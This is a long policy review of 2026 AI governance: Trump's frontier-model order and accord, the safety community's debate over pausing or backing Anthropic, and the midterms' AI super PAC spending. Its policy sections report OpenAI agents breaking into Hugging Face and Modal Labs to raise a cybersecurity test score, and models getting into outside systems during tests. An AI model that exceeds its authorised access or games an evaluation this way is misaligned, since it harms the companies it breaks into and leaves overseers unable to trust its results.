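In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Outsiders could not easily check how dangerous it was. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos had made finding flaws much easier in practice.

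David Sacks, the most prominent opponent of new rules inside the White House, stepped down as Trump's AI chief in late March but remained an adviser. On 4 May news outlets reported that the administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, which would require government approval before release. The next day CAISI, the government's AI testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

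These agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may also supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. The talk of pre-clearance was new, but CAISI had tested models from two of the five companies for some time. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) therefore overstates the change in CAISI's own work when it describes a sharp change of approach.

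Some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, while others wanted it to be mandatory for every new model, according to the Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, proposed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for new medicines. The Center for AI Policy had lobbied for something similar for two years without getting it into law.

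The draft that reached Trump was milder. The Colorado television station KRDO reported that one version let developers volunteer their most capable models for early review, and that the government might get access for 90 days before public release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support for the voluntary system (Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026)). Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives around him.

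Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump that morning or the evening before, and he called off the signing. He told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said that Trump "just hates regulation", that Sacks hated the order too, and that it was "just something doomers wanted". The conversations and the cancellation are well documented, but it is less clear that anyone had to change Trump's mind, since the same source gave Trump's own dislike of regulation as the main reason.

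### What Trump signed on 2 June

Twelve days later Trump signed a revised order. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
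3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose which partners get the model early, for example to protect critical infrastructure.

The last step resembles what Anthropic had already done on its own with Mythos. Another clause prevents officials from using this section to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's own deputy, pushed for that clause. Sacks also secured the shorter access period and kept the system voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

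Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the new order "nearly identical" to the one Trump had rejected. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences in the section on frontier models (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The access period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary joined the officials whom the lead agencies had to consult. The cancellation therefore reduced the government's time with each model by up to 60 days, a serious loss if a thorough test takes months, but the basic design survived.

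In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray described the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. CAISI's agreements came earlier, but this was the first time Trump had personally ordered such a system.

Unlike Biden's order, which required developers to report to the government, Trump's requires nothing of them, but it lets the government examine a model directly if the developer agrees. Trump's order is also narrower because it deals only with hacking.

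The June order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role, while the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work. An industry source asked Axios in May what expertise the Treasury had in this area. Advocates had spent much of 2025 defending CAISI as the government's centre for testing AI, so the choice of other agencies was a setback for them, even though the order was a partial success.

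### A secret framework and a "morally binding" accord

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

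A coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the secrecy helped the large companies that had read it, since open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to do badly on a published test to escape review. It is harder to see why the procedure has to be secret too. Without seeing the procedure, advocates can't tell whether the reviews are strict or even whether any have taken place.

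By September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. Trump responded with a pledge. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that companies should set up for frontier models:

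- controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, including controls to stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, including biological and chemical ones. It also includes outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required and Trump's 2025 action plan left out. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House had obtained similar promises from many of the same companies in July 2023. The accord mentions that laws might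 eventually follow, but Vice President JD Vance said the day the accord was unveiled that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026)). Anyone who wants to prohibit superintelligence in the older sense now sounds, in official language, as if they want to ban all AI.

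CAISI also got a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A month later PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The arrangement might give testers more influence over Trump's decisions, but it could also expose them to pressure over their findings.

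### Talks with China

Trump also discussed AI with China that autumn. After a summit in September, the United States announced a government dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account of the meeting, China called for keeping AI "always under human control".

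Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Such an agreement would be close to one of the limits Anthropic had wanted in its Pentagon contract.

The talks matter most to advocates who want an international halt, such as MIRI. Opponents of strict rules often argue that China would keep developing AI anyway, but cooperation is harder to dismiss when Trump is discussing it himself. Still, a dialogue and a channel for incidents don't restrict anyone, so the talks don't show that he would accept a treaty that limits American developers.

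The administration's steps in 2026 had very different legal weight.

| Step | Form | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | Signed by CAISI and each company | Companies that chose to sign |
| Review of hacking ability, June | Executive order | Federal agencies; developers may decline |
| Testing framework, August | Unpublished government document | Nobody outside government, since the order makes it voluntary |
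| Accord with six companies, September | Signed pledge | The signatories, but only "morally" |
| Dialogue with China, September | Government announcement | No known obligations |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Announcement by Trump | No known obligations for companies |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Trump's remark after a meeting | Nobody |

### Why the administration moved

The alarm over Mythos best explains when the administration acted and what it acted on. Reports of pre-clearance appeared within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and the June order covers hacking but none of the other dangers advocates had raised. The accord's clause on models that hack similarly followed a summer in which several had done so. Yet everyone involved knew about Mythos and still disagreed about whether the government should review models. The new capability brought the issue to Trump's attention,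 and lobbying by Sacks and others then determined many of the terms.

Populist conservatives may have made it politically risky for Trump to do nothing. Fortune reported in May that much of his movement favoured AI regulation, and Axios described him as trying to balance light rules against growing hostility to AI, including in his own party. This could explain why he returned to the order so soon after rejecting it. But published accounts of the negotiations don't show that any populist leader changed the text, and the order contains nothing about children, jobs or data centres, the subjects populists raised most often.

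There is even less evidence that safety groups persuaded anyone. The same accounts mention officials, investors and company executives, but no safety group. The source who said "doomers" wanted the order was trying to discredit it, so the remark is weak evidence of who influenced the draft, though it shows that opponents still found the label useful. Advocates' outreach in 2025 probably helped indirectly. They were among those who had argued for keeping CAISI, which by May 2026 was ready to sign agreements with more companies.

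These events fit fairly well with the explanation that Trump's investor allies drove the reversal of Biden's policies. The administration adopted a measure that Sacks disliked, but only after he had helped to weaken it. The events fit less well with the idea that Republicans reject safety proposals because of who supports them, since Anthropic had backed the voluntary system.

### How advocates read the episode

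According to Axios, advocates of AI regulation in Washington were relieved in May that the White House was finally going to act, but the cancelled signing left them unsure whether it would. Those who think Republicans can be persuaded have a good deal of evidence. Less than a year and a half after revoking Biden's order, Trump set up a review of his own, and some of his officials wanted to make it mandatory. In October, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed ways to strengthen Trump's order and argued that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

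Others drew a less hopeful lesson from the collapse of the May order. Officials from several departments had negotiated its wording for weeks, and Trump dropped it after less than a day of conversations with people outside that process. Sacks no longer ran AI policy at the White House but still got much of what he wanted. Any group that relies on access to officials risks having someone with better access speak to the president last. The June order is also as easy to revoke as Biden's was.

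Leicht had expected officials to look for trusted experts after a shock like Mythos. When it came, they turned mainly to security agencies and the AI companies, which suggests that safety groups had not regained their 2023 standing. The June order gives more support to Whittlestone's advice to find policies that also serve officials' existing goals, since it adopts some of the monitoring and crisis preparation she had given as examples.

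## Stop development or back the most careful company? The 2026 dispute

The first post-mortems, in 2025, dealt mostly with governments and parties. A second round in 2026 dealt with companies, above all Anthropic. In spring 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a LessWrong user's series of posts, *Have we already lost?* (2026), asked whether AI safety advocates had passed the point after which catastrophe was likely and out of their control. The writer answered no but thought that much of what advocates had relied on in 2024 had failed.

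### The plan of 2024

The writer reconstructed the plan as follows:

1. Buy time. Developers would promise in advance to stop scaling up their models if tests revealed dangerous abilities. A less favoured option was for one developer to get many months ahead and spend that lead on safety.
2. Get useful research out of AI. Makeshift methods of aligning or controlling AI would be enough, provided they worked on systems that could double or triple researchers' productivity.
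3. Use that research to solve the remaining technical and political problems. Advocates put the least effort into this step, and many hoped to "wing it".

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that companies and politicians would accept conditional limits. It also assumed that people would need AI's help to solve alignment in time. Advocates therefore invested heavily in Anthropic, where they could do technical research, set an example with voluntary commitments and have some say in how the industry developed.

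One reader replied that this was the plan of people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field. MIRI, for example, was already seeking a worldwide halt.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* explains what went wrong.

| What the plan relied on | The writer's view in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies keeping conditional promises | Most adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, xAI had plausibly broken its own, and Anthropic had loosened the one it pioneered |
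| Enough time | AI might do nearly all coding by 2028 |
| Ambitious research, such as a full account of how models work inside | Work continued, but no programme had paid off in a big way |
| A government open to safety policy | The Trump administration opposed "AI safety" by name and made international cooperation less likely |
| Anthropic as one important place to work among several | Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill |

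The writer had helped propose the conditional promises, so the first row is an admission as well as a criticism. The last row is not clearly a failure. If the aim was to have a careful company in the lead, many safety researchers had to work there. But the arrangement would do harm if Anthropic was wrong about an important question, or if profit and status distorted its judgement. The writer concluded that the community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic".

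Several readers thought this was exaggerated. One found it plausible for technical work but false for policy and public opinion. Another explained that technical researchers depend on the large companies because small models do not show most of the worrying behaviour and companies publish their findings late or not at all. The readers were right about groups such as MIRI, ControlAI and FLI, which do not need access to Anthropic's models. But Anthropic was the largest known donor to Public First.

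The writer called the Trump administration "exceedingly stupid, corrupt, and chaotic", and a reader objected that such language makes a national agreement harder to reach. The reader also thought Anthropic could have won conservatives' trust by publicly correcting evidence of racial bias in AI models.

Anthropic also appears among the reasons for hope in the third part of *Have we already lost?*. In 2024 many people doubted that it could keep up with richer rivals, but by 2026 its best models were as good as OpenAI's. The writer added that simple alignment methods had worked for longer than some expected and that nobody had yet seen models coherently pursue goals of their own, though this last point soon looked weaker.

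### Calls to slow down

In June Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed details of hacking by its agents, which had broken into at least two companies that summer, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its training after the breach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

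A week later, employees of the frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort, writing that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

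Amodei (2026) went further in September, on the weekend after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of new AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that the agents in the OpenAI incident had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet.

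He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
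- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

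On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, people would lose the benefits of AI, and he believed developers could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever ceased to believe it could be built safely.

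Anthropic took some steps of its own. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) compares them with the proposed law.

| | Main request or commitment | How it differs from a halt |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Government help with tools for slowing down | Nobody has to slow down yet |
| Amodei's September essay | Evaluators inside companies, then agreements among developers and governments | Training continues, with more time for safety work |
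| Amodei's November essay | A law that includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps improve the next | Development continues at a limited speed |
| Anthropic's own steps, November | A 14-day wait, and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining (the first main stage of training) its next model | One company slows down briefly, and its rivals need not |

The length of the wait matters a lot. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year. Suppose a company used to need six months to produce a much better model and now needs three. A 14-day wait would lengthen this to about three and a half months, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would bring it back to five or six. The true effect would probably be smaller, since people and older models could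 keep working during the wait.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators (Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). But a company that slows down alone may still fall behind. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition, profit and opposition from Trump among the obstacles to a joint slowdown.

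### Alexander's case against stopping alone

People who feared human extinction from AI then argued about what to do if there was no joint slowdown. On 10 November, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) summarised the choice in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Advocates could try to convince developers to stop advancing capabilities, or try to keep the developers they considered most responsible in the lead.

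Scott Alexander had started the latest round with an essay called "Against SURA". The letters stand for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander used the name for three demands:

- A company worried about alignment should stop, even if its rivals will continue.
- Its worried employees should resign, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than the others.
- A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI development, even if other countries will not.

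Alexander did not oppose a global pause. He called it Plan A, after a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. He called everything else Plan C. In one version, careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, work on making it safe, and release it only when a less careful company is about to overtake them.

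Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarized Alexander's argument before answering it. Alexander argued that Plan A is best but will probably fail, so many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. Plan C, in his view, needs companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment. If those people resign or their companies stop, less careful developers will build superintelligence instead. He also thought that demands to stop unilaterally would make a global pause less likely.

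Whether a wave of resignations would improve humanity's chance of survival depends on how much it would raise the chance of a global pause and how much it would lower the chance of survival without one. Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that a pause has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and that humanity's chance of survival is 90 per cent with a pause and 50 per cent without one. The overall chance of survival is then 58 per cent. If resignations raised the chance of a pause to 25 per cent but cut the chance of survival without one to 40 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 52.5 per cent. If they cut it only to 48 per cent, the overall chance would rise slightly, to 58.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and people with different estimates can consistently take different sides.

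### The replies

Mowshowitz agreed that a global pause might well fail and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he thought that moderate pressure on companies could help under either plan, and that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thought public resignations obviously work. Coxon's resignation gives this view some support. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that several chief executives called for a slowdown within days. But Amodei gave other reasons for his essay, and employees had begun asking in July for ways to slow down.

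In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defended a more limited stop. A leading company would halt its research on new capabilities, on terms it chose, and move the staff to alignment and products. If its rivals did not follow, it would resume training. The company would lose some time to its rivals, but it would avoid much of the harm Alexander feared because it would keep its people and income.

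Irving also disputed the idea that companies would more easily promise to pause if others did. To keep such a promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies seldom do. The record of conditional promises in *Have we already lost?* supports his argument.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C on moral grounds. He compared it with openly nationalist calls for America to win the AI race. He found the tone very different but the plan essentially the same, because in both cases a small group decides that it is good and must therefore get dangerous technology first. He had only "medium confidence" in his argument. Alexander's version differs in its purpose, to gain time for safety work, but outsiders would have to trust the company to use the time that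 way.

Others thought advocates worried too much about stopping for too long. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argued that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little. She also thought that a society that paused AI was unlikely to forget about it and never restart, and that involving the public was not very dangerous. Her first argument is persuasive for anyone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility, but it does not answer Alexander's fear that a unilateral stop would leave the danger in place and put other people in charge of it.

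The choice also looked more urgent because some advocates had lost hope in legislation, which left them only the companies to influence. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that METR's findings had convinced some advocates that it was too late for a political solution, a view it called defeatist and premature.

### How much of a lead Anthropic would have

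Plan C works only if the careful company gets far enough ahead to do something useful with the extra time. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique by the pseudonymous LessWrong user CA23, argued that Anthropic's lead would probably be less than a month. The 2024 plan had called for a lead of many months.

CA23 inferred from Anthropic's behaviour that its strategy is to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to do alignment research until its lead runs out, and then gamble on a decisive final step. CA23 also said in Anthropic's favour that its models misbehave less than OpenAI's, that its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

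Amodei describes the strategy differently. He uses "race to the top" to mean getting companies to compete on safety, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

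OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators after Anthropic did is some evidence for Amodei's account, but companies, including Anthropic, have also weakened their conditional promises, which is evidence against it. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a small test. If rivals also slow down, Amodei and Irving will both have an example of one company influencing others. If rivals use the time to catch up, Alexander's worry about stopping alone will look stronger, but so will CA23's doubt that Anthropic has much of a lead to give up.

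The other large question is how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic looks good to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that the outlook is grim if they are much harder. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complained that Amodei asserts the more hopeful view without arguing for it. Amodei reported incidents at Anthropic similar to OpenAI's, though less severe. The case for backing a careful developer would be stronger if such incidents became rarer as models grew more capable, and weaker if they became more common even at the most careful company.

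Staff at Anthropic have also argued for preparing to slow down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), writing in a personal capacity, treated the ability to restrain AI development as one of three things safety requires, along with better safety methods and better estimates of risk.

### Regulatory capture and conflict of interest

Amodei's call for a slowdown revived David Sacks's 2025 charge of regulatory capture. *保安全还是保速度？* ("Safety or speed?") (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, noted that strict standards and compulsory tests could shut out start-ups, universities and open-source developers. It also noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public.

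The critics objected for different reasons, and some had interests of their own. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train AI models, said of the slowdown, "We won't let this happen". Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk, recalled that OpenAI had held back its model GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019, when Amodei worked there. LeCun had laughed then and thought people should laugh again.

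Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition was pushing companies towards recklessness and granted that Amodei's concern was genuine. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the man proposing the rules ran the company that was winning. Amodei had written that American developers would keep their "commercial advantage" in a coordinated slowdown. That may make companies more willing to agree, but it also means a slowdown could protect the current leaders.

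The best answer to Karpf is that Amodei asked for laws and outside evaluators as well as voluntary promises, and that Anthropic admitted evaluators before any law required it. Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The evaluators' value depends on their independence. The investor Gavin Baker considered third-party evaluation the only practical proposal, but he thought the evaluators must have no connection with any developer. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is also much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone.

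Such answers no longer satisfied some safety advocates. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's record share sale, the Center for AI Safety led the MisAnthropic Statement, a public protest against the company's risk-taking. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The center's newsletter had set out the dispute eight days earlier, and the center had now taken a side against Anthropic. OpenAI, by contrast, had said in September that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work.

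Leicht argued in *Anthropic Against Itself* that Anthropic's roles conflict even if its intentions are good. Developers may soon use their most capable models only internally, so a company willing to warn the public about those models would be very valuable. People would have some reason to believe its warnings, because a developer can lose money by raising a false alarm. But Anthropic also campaigns for particular policies, and Leicht thought this made it harder for the company to both develop models and warn about them.

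A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn gave advocates a concrete example. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it was a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing.

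## What the November 2026 midterms showed

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by margins almost nobody had predicted. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, in North Carolina, South Carolina, Texas, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas and Maine. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) cited an NBC projection that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats. Nearly all the candidates attacked by AI safety groups and their populist allies lost. But so did many Republicans those groups had ignored and most of the Republicans they had supported, so it is hard to tell what their money achieved.

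### How each network's candidates did

Leading the Future, an industry network that wants a single set of light federal rules in place of state laws, lost its biggest general-election bet. Two of its super PACs supported Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put the spending on Graham at $4.8 million, but Gage found only $3.2 million in federal filings.

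Observers disagree about how many competitive races the network lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one, in South Carolina. Gage counts three, adding Aaron Flint's in Montana and Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina. Timing may explain part of the difference, since White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the network's $509,000 for Buckhout as primary spending, and she won her primary. Most of the network's winners held safe seats.

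Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and runs a super PAC for each party, reportedly backed 17 congressional candidates, 10 of whom won. One winner was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will represent San Francisco in Congress. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC that supported him.

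The populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attacked candidates instead of supporting them, and every general-election candidate they attacked lost. The table uses Gage's results, which go up to 6 November.

| Network | Results it wanted | Results it did not want |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) and candidates in safe seats won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |
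| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania) and Wiener won | None in the general election; Alex Bores had lost his primary |
| Public First, Republicans | Senator Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) won | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida) lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan lost | None |
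| Guardrails Alliance | Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely and Jimmy Gomez lost | None |

The two industry-funded networks also backed opposing candidates in Florida, where Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat Singer, supported by Public First. If that race was competitive, Gage is wrong that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered.

### What the spending totals count

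News reports gave very different totals for the money AI groups spent, mostly because some included crypto spending. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Molly White, who tracks both industries for her newsletter Citation Needed, put their combined super PAC spending at $250 million. Crypto accounted for $170 million of that, leaving about $80 million for AI.

| Total | Who reported it | What it counts |
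|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage, using Transformer's tracker | AI super PACs' independent spending up to 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan, using White's tracker | AI super PACs' spending in 68 House and Senate races |
| $250 million | White | Super PAC spending by both AI and crypto |

The two AI-only totals are close, and they probably differ because they count different groups. Bloomberg reported a larger figure, $110 million, which may include money that super PAC trackers leave out, such as advertising by nonprofits, or may cover more organisations. White's *Election results* gives a similar figure from election night, $112 million, but it covers only general-election spending and includes crypto.

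By Gage's count, AI safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million and the industry side spent $27.9 million, a surprising result because Leading the Future had looked likely to overwhelm its opponents. Much of the safety side's advantage came from the Bores primary, where it outspent the industry by about $11 million. The two sides' spending in that race made up more than a third of all AI super PAC money.

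All of these totals date from before 3 December, the deadline for committees' post-election reports. Those reports are more likely to change what is known about donors than about spending, because super PACs report most of their spending much sooner.

### Why eleven out of eleven proves little

The two populist groups targeted ten people, and all ten lost. Supporters can count 11 defeats because Husted, the Ohio senator, was on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten were Republicans running in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

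The groups also chose opponents who were likely to be vulnerable. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Guardrails Alliance was targeting candidates in competitive districts. That is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it produces a good record even if the advertisements change nothing. As an illustration with invented figures, if each of the nine Republicans already had a 90 per cent chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent chance each, that would fall to about 13 per cent. A national wave affects many races at once, so it makes nine losses more likely than they would be if the races were independent.

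Republicans whom the populist groups did not target provide a rough comparison. In the Senate, the groups targeted Husted in Ohio and Marshall in Kansas, but Republicans also lost their seats in North Carolina, South Carolina, Texas, Iowa and Maine. In the House, Newsweek named 13 defeated Republicans the day after the election. Only Bresnahan and Van Orden were on the populists' lists. Public First had opposed Gabe Evans in Colorado and supported the Democrat who beat Ryan Mackenzie in Pennsylvania. The other nine were on none of these lists. They included Mariannette Miller-Meeks and Zach Nunn in Iowa, Brian Fitzpatrick and Scott Perry in Pennsylvania, and Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, whom the Center for AI Policy had endorsed in an earlier election.

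A proper test would compare vote shares in targeted and untargeted districts that had looked equally close before the election. Nobody appears to have published one yet. Such a test might still find that the advertisements reduced Republicans' vote share by a percentage point or two, which a list of winners and losers can't show.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together probably had little effect on the Ohio race, where a much larger sum failed to save Husted. Crypto super PACs spent $64 million to help him and stop his opponent, Sherrod Brown. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million on all its targets by mid-October, and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million.

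The Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, so Guardrails Alliance has its best claim to influence in that race. But many things could have decided a single close race.

Newsweek claimed more broadly that strong supporters of AI were especially likely to lose. Its scorecard classed 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans as "boosters". But most Republicans in Congress supported data centres, so most Republican losers would probably have been boosters anyway. To show that supporting AI hurt the losers, Newsweek would need to compare them with Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts.

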